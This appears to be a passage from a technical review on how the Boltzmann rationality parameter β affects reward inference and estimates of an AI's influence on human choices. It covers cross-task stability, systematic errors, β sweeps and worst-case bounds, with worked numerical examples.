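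β also affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting. Demonstrations were the most informative for highly rational simulated people, but comparisons were better for noisy ones, even when β was the same for both. A very noisy person who can choose among many routes will often pick one that reveals nothing about their goal, whereas a comparison can leave such routes out.

### Whether to guess high or low

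Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did more harm to reward inference than underestimating it. They offer three propositions to explain why:

- If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the program assumes.
- A higher assumed β makes the program more confident in what it infers.
- If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

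The last proposition follows from the choice rule, which gives a mistaken choice a probability of at most exp(−β × value gap). The value gap is the difference in value between the best option and the chosen one. Suppose a diner who wants the fish orders the soup by accident, and an observer initially thinks all four dishes are equally likely to be the favourite. After the order, the observer gives the fish a probability of 17.5% if they assume β = 1, 4.3% if they assume β = 3 and 0.7% if they assume β = 5 (own arithmetic).

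The proof of the first proposition has a gap because it omits the sum in the denominator of the choice rule. If a perfect diner values the fish at 1, a reward function that assigns it 10 explains their orders even better. The proposition still holds when the candidate reward functions contain the same values in different orders, as on the menu. The argument against overestimating β rests mainly on the other two propositions, so this gap does not undermine it.

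This finding is compatible with the earlier result that reward inference tolerates any error in the temperature. The earlier result assumes enough data to learn the person's choice probabilities exactly, and an algorithm that can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues' program had only five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate reward functions.

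The advice to guess low doesn't carry over to estimates of power and influence. Suppose the true β is 3 (own arithmetic, with ζ = 2 for power):

| Estimate | Assuming β = 1 | True value, β = 3 | Assuming β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-attainment power on the menu | −0.15 bits | 1.60 bits | 1.94 bits |
| Twenty-question form completed correctly | 0.19% | 38% | 87% |
| Influence of narrowing a gap from 1 to 0.5 | 10.9 points | 13.5 points | 6.9 points |
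| Influence of reversing a gap from 0.1 to −0.1 | 5.0 points | 14.9 points | 24.5 points |

On the menu, the low guess causes an error five times as large as the high guess does. For the intervention that narrows the gap, both guesses underestimate the AI's influence. For a researcher worried about missing a loss of control, a low β is the cautious assumption when estimating power, but it would hide most of the influence of reversing a small gap.

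### Whether β carries over from one task to another

A researcher could measure β once in a simple game and use that value everywhere only if β were a fixed trait. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In one task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. In another, they looked for a gold coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box switched without warning.

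The mean fitted temperature was 0.095 for the butterflies and 0.33 for the boxes, or β values of about 10.5 and 3. If a participant had learned to value one option 0.5 more than another, they would pick it 99.5% of the time at β = 10.5 and 82% of the time at β = 3 (own arithmetic). Temperatures differed more between the tasks than between people doing the same task.

Eckstein and colleagues point out that frequent switches call for exploration, so some of the behaviour modelled as noise in the box task may be sensible. Part of the difference in β may also come from differences between the models, since the butterfly model included forgetting and the box model included a tendency to repeat choices.

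Differences between people carried over only partly from task to task. People who were noisier than average in the butterfly task tended to be noisier in the other two, but noise in the box task didn't predict noise in the third task. Most of these relationships were weaker than they would have been if each person had used the same parameters in every task.

*The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 548 people and five tasks. Most fitted parameters were fairly stable when 115 of the participants repeated the tasks two weeks later. But the strongest correlation between inverse temperatures from different tasks was about 0.35, even after allowing for measurement noise, so one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other (own arithmetic). People seem to have a fairly stable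 β for a particular task, but it is a poor predictor of their β in a different one.

β can also change within a task. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, people's fitted inverse temperature was lower when the outcomes they were learning from were noisier. An AI that made outcomes less predictable might therefore lower β as well as reducing what people's actions can achieve.

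Game theorists have been trying for longer to reuse their counterpart to β. This is λ, which *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) calls the *precision* parameter. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) uses a single λ of 1.05 for all the two-player games in an experiment by Selten and Chmura, because that value gave the best overall fit. Fitting each game separately could still give different values. According to *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023), estimates of λ can differ by an order of magnitude between games. The paper shows that λ can stay consistent if the model also allows some strategies to stand out to players.

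A more basic problem is that the Boltzmann rule treats raising the stakes as equivalent to raising β. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) tested the model's predictions about payoff size and found little support for them. A model that allowed for differences between players fitted significantly better. Simulations in which people choose more carefully just because the stakes are higher therefore need evidence that people do so in the setting being simulated.

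Differences between people can make β look unstable even if everyone follows the Boltzmann rule exactly. Suppose half of a group has β = 1 and the other half β = 5. Fitting one β to the whole group would give 2.9 from choices with a value gap of 0.2, 1.8 with a gap of 1, and 1.2 with a gap of 3 (own arithmetic). *Homogeneity Bias* warns against expecting such estimates to agree across games, and recommends using data that span the full range of payoffs.

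Some of the variation may be predictable. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) finds that noise depends on how hard it is to identify the best move, and builds a complexity index from features of the game. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index, though the correlation was weak (0.21). An index like this could help researchers choose calibration tasks similar in difficulty to the one they want to study, though fitting β in the task itself would be safer.

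### Setting β for each example

If β varies with the situation, a model can vary it too. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function of the state. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* goes further and sets β for each training example. A language model estimates the probability D that a person's stated preference reflects a cognitive bias, and the method then calculates

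β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is 0.98 for a preference with a 10% chance of being biased and 0.02 for one with a 90% chance (own arithmetic), so the second has almost no effect on training.

The paper tests the method on questions designed to provoke biases, with training labels that favour the biased answer three times out of four by default. It reports that the trained models became significantly less likely to prefer biased answers and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, the method tunes k and θ on questions whose unbiased answers are known, and ordinary preference data rarely include such answers.

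This kind of β is not much use for simulating a person. D depends on which answer the person chose, so an answer that avoids the bias on a tricky question still gets full weight. But a simulation needs a value for β before the person chooses. The formula also keeps β below 1, because its purpose is to weight evidence. A β of 0.98 gives the label nearly full weight in this method, but on the four-option menu it would mean the diner gets the wrong dish more than half the time.

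### Errors that no β can express

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. An observer who knows that the person wants a short walk and applies the Boltzmann model will predict route B on the fifth day just as confidently as on the first, because the model treats each day's error as independent of the others. A lower β makes the prediction less confident, but no positive β makes route A the most likely choice.

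Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann rule to policies. A person adopts a policy with probability proportional to exp(β × expected return) and keeps following it, so their past actions help predict their future ones. In a simplified version on the four-option menu, each diner picks one dish and orders it every day. At β = 3, 13% of diners pick a wrong dish and keep ordering it. Under the ordinary Boltzmann rule, which has diners choose independently each day, the chance of ordering the same wrong dish four days in a row is about 1 in 95,000 (own arithmetic). The two models give identical probabilities for any single day, so a researcher who sees only one order per diner would estimate the same β under either.

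They tested their model on recordings of people playing the cooking game Overcooked. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate human play, although it used only the earlier part of the same game, less than three minutes of play. Assistants trained with the policy version also cooperated better with a simulated human player than those trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model.

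Consistent errors can change conclusions about control. Asking a person to confirm an order helps if they make independent mistakes at a fixed rate, but someone whose mistakes come from a fixed misunderstanding will confirm the wrong order. Someone who keeps giving the same wrong answer will also never complete a form, however many times they retry.

Chan and colleagues create other systematic errors by changing how a simulated person calculates long-run value. For example, a short-sighted person discounts later rewards too heavily, an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a loss-averse person gives losses too much weight. When their algorithm treated such people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its estimates of their rewards could be worse than its initial estimates. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of irrationality, even with the wrong strength.

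Fitting β can reduce this harm. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β improved reward inference for short-sighted people and for those who focus on the most intense moment of an experience. It made no difference for optimists, whose best-fitting β varied with the reward function. Even where fitting helped, it often did much worse than a correct model of the bias. A close fit also didn't guarantee accurate inference. Boltzmann policies matched the most short-sighted people almost perfectly, but did so about equally well for many reward functions, so inference couldn't identify the true one.

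A single β can fail to predict an AI's influence if the researcher misjudges how short-sighted a person is. Suppose a person with β = 5 discounts rewards by half at each step (γ = 0.5), but a researcher assumes a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The researcher would fit a β of 0.014 to the person's choices between nothing and a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps. If an AI cut the wait to one step, the researcher would predict that the person takes the reward 50.3% of the time, but the person would take it 92% of the time (own arithmetic).

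### Sweeping β and marking where the conclusion changes

Since a single fitted β can mislead, researchers should recompute their results over a range of values. Plots of these results should show β multiplied by a typical value gap on the horizontal axis, so that readers who use other reward units can compare them. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* similarly reports λ multiplied by the average difference between the best and worst payoffs in each decision.

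The sweep should mark any β at which the conclusion changes, along with the range that the data support. For the diner who got 90% of orders right, that gives the following ranges (own arithmetic):

| | 18 of 20 orders right | 180 of 200 orders right |
|---|---|---|
| β | 2.1 to 5.1 | 2.9 to 3.8 |
| Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2) | 1.1 to 1.9 bits | 1.5 to 1.8 bits |
| Effective empowerment, one fixed goal | 0.2 to 1.3 bits | 0.4 to 0.8 bits |
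| Influence of narrowing a gap from 1 to 0.5 | 7 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Influence of reversing a gap from 0.1 to −0.1 | 10 to 25 points | 14 to 19 points |

With twenty orders, the range for β includes 2.8, where the ranking changes, so we can't tell which intervention has more influence. Two hundred orders are just enough to conclude that reversing the tiny gap has more. This assumes that the diner's β on the menu also applies to the two-option choices, which the evidence across tasks gives little reason to expect. A researcher who cares about the ranking should therefore collect the 200 choices in the setting where the AI will act.

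The influence estimates for two interventions depend on the same β, so the researcher should compare them at each value of β. If one intervention has more influence throughout the supported range of β, the ranking is secure even if the two ranges of estimates overlap.

### Averaging over uncertain β

When researchers need a single number, calculating the AI's influence at the mean β can give a very different result from averaging the influence over the plausible values of β. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, and an AI narrows a gap from 1 to 0.5. Its influence is 1.2 points at β = 0.1 and 0.7 points at β = 10, so the average is about 1 point. At the mean β of 5.05, the influence is nearly 7 points, and at the geometric mean of 1, it is 11 points (own arithmetic). Both figures are too high because they describe a person between the two extremes, who is easier to sway than a person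 at either one.

Using the mean β also overstates goal-attainment power on the menu. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 5, average power is 0.90 bits, but at the mean β of 3 it is 1.60 bits (own arithmetic).

The right average depends on why β is uncertain. If a person's β is fixed at either 1 or 5 and the researcher doesn't know which, average power is the mean of the two scores, 0.90 bits. If the person's β switches unpredictably between 1 and 5, their chance of getting the intended dish averages 72.8%, which gives a power of 1.08 bits (own arithmetic). Influence measured in percentage points is the same in both cases, because the difference between average choice probabilities equals the average of the differences.

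An average over β can be correct and still be far from the AI's actual influence on any one person. When the AI reverses a gap from 0.1 to −0.1, its influence is 0.5 points at β = 0.1 and 46 points at β = 10. The average of the two is 23 points, but the AI either has almost no influence on the person or changes their choice nearly half the time. The report should therefore give the range alongside the average.

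### Worst cases and best fits

A worst-case report gives the least favourable result over a range of β, without assigning probabilities to the values. The researcher has to check the whole range because the worst case may lie between the endpoints. In the example where the gap narrows from 1 to 0.5, influence is about 1 point at β = 0.1 and β = 10, but reaches 15 points at β ≈ 2.1.

That peak is the highest value at any β, so a researcher can report it as a limit without estimating β. An AI that halves the gap between two options and changes nothing else can shift the probability of a Boltzmann-rational person's choice by at most 15 percentage points, whatever the size of the gap. If the AI reverses the gap instead, its influence approaches 100 points as β grows (own arithmetic). In that case, if the data don't limit β from above, the worst case shows only that the AI might completely determine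 the choice.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses another method to avoid assuming a value of β. To measure how far an agent's behaviour serves a given utility function, it chooses the β at which the model predicts that behaviour most accurately. The goal-directedness score depends on that accuracy, so an agent can count as goal-directed without being optimal. For the diner with 18 correct orders out of 20, the best fit is β = 3.3, which predicts each order 1.37 bits better on average than random guessing (own arithmetic).

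Using the best-fitting β suits a description of past behaviour, but it can give false confidence in predictions about what an AI might do to a person. Values of 2.1 and 5.1 fit the diner's data only moderately worse than 3.3, and the influence of narrowing the gap is more than twice as large at the lower value. A reasonable compromise is to use the likelihood to decide which values of β are plausible, then report the best fit together with the highest and lowest results within that range. If people's errors might be systematic, the researcher should also repeat the exercise with another model of error, because a range of β covers only uncertainty about how random the errors are.

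### Published sweeps

As of October 2026, no published study appears to sweep β and report how measured human empowerment or AI influence changes. Heitzig and Potham come closest by remarking that power falls as β decreases, but they don't plot or tabulate the change.

Sweeps are easier to find in research on reward inference. Chan and colleagues vary the strength of each kind of irrationality and, separately, the strength the algorithm assumes. Ghosal and colleagues generate feedback at many values of β and compare the default, fitted and true values. Both studies measure how well a program learns what people want, so their curves can't replace a sweep that measures how much control people have.

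Overcooked would suit a first sweep of β because ESR, the assistant trained on effective empowerment, already has results there. A researcher could replace the imitated cook with a Boltzmann-rational one and vary β, but Laidlaw and Dragan's results suggest that such a cook would not play like real people, at least at the settings they tried. A more informative sweep would also vary β in their policy version and check at each value how well the simulated cook predicts recorded human play.
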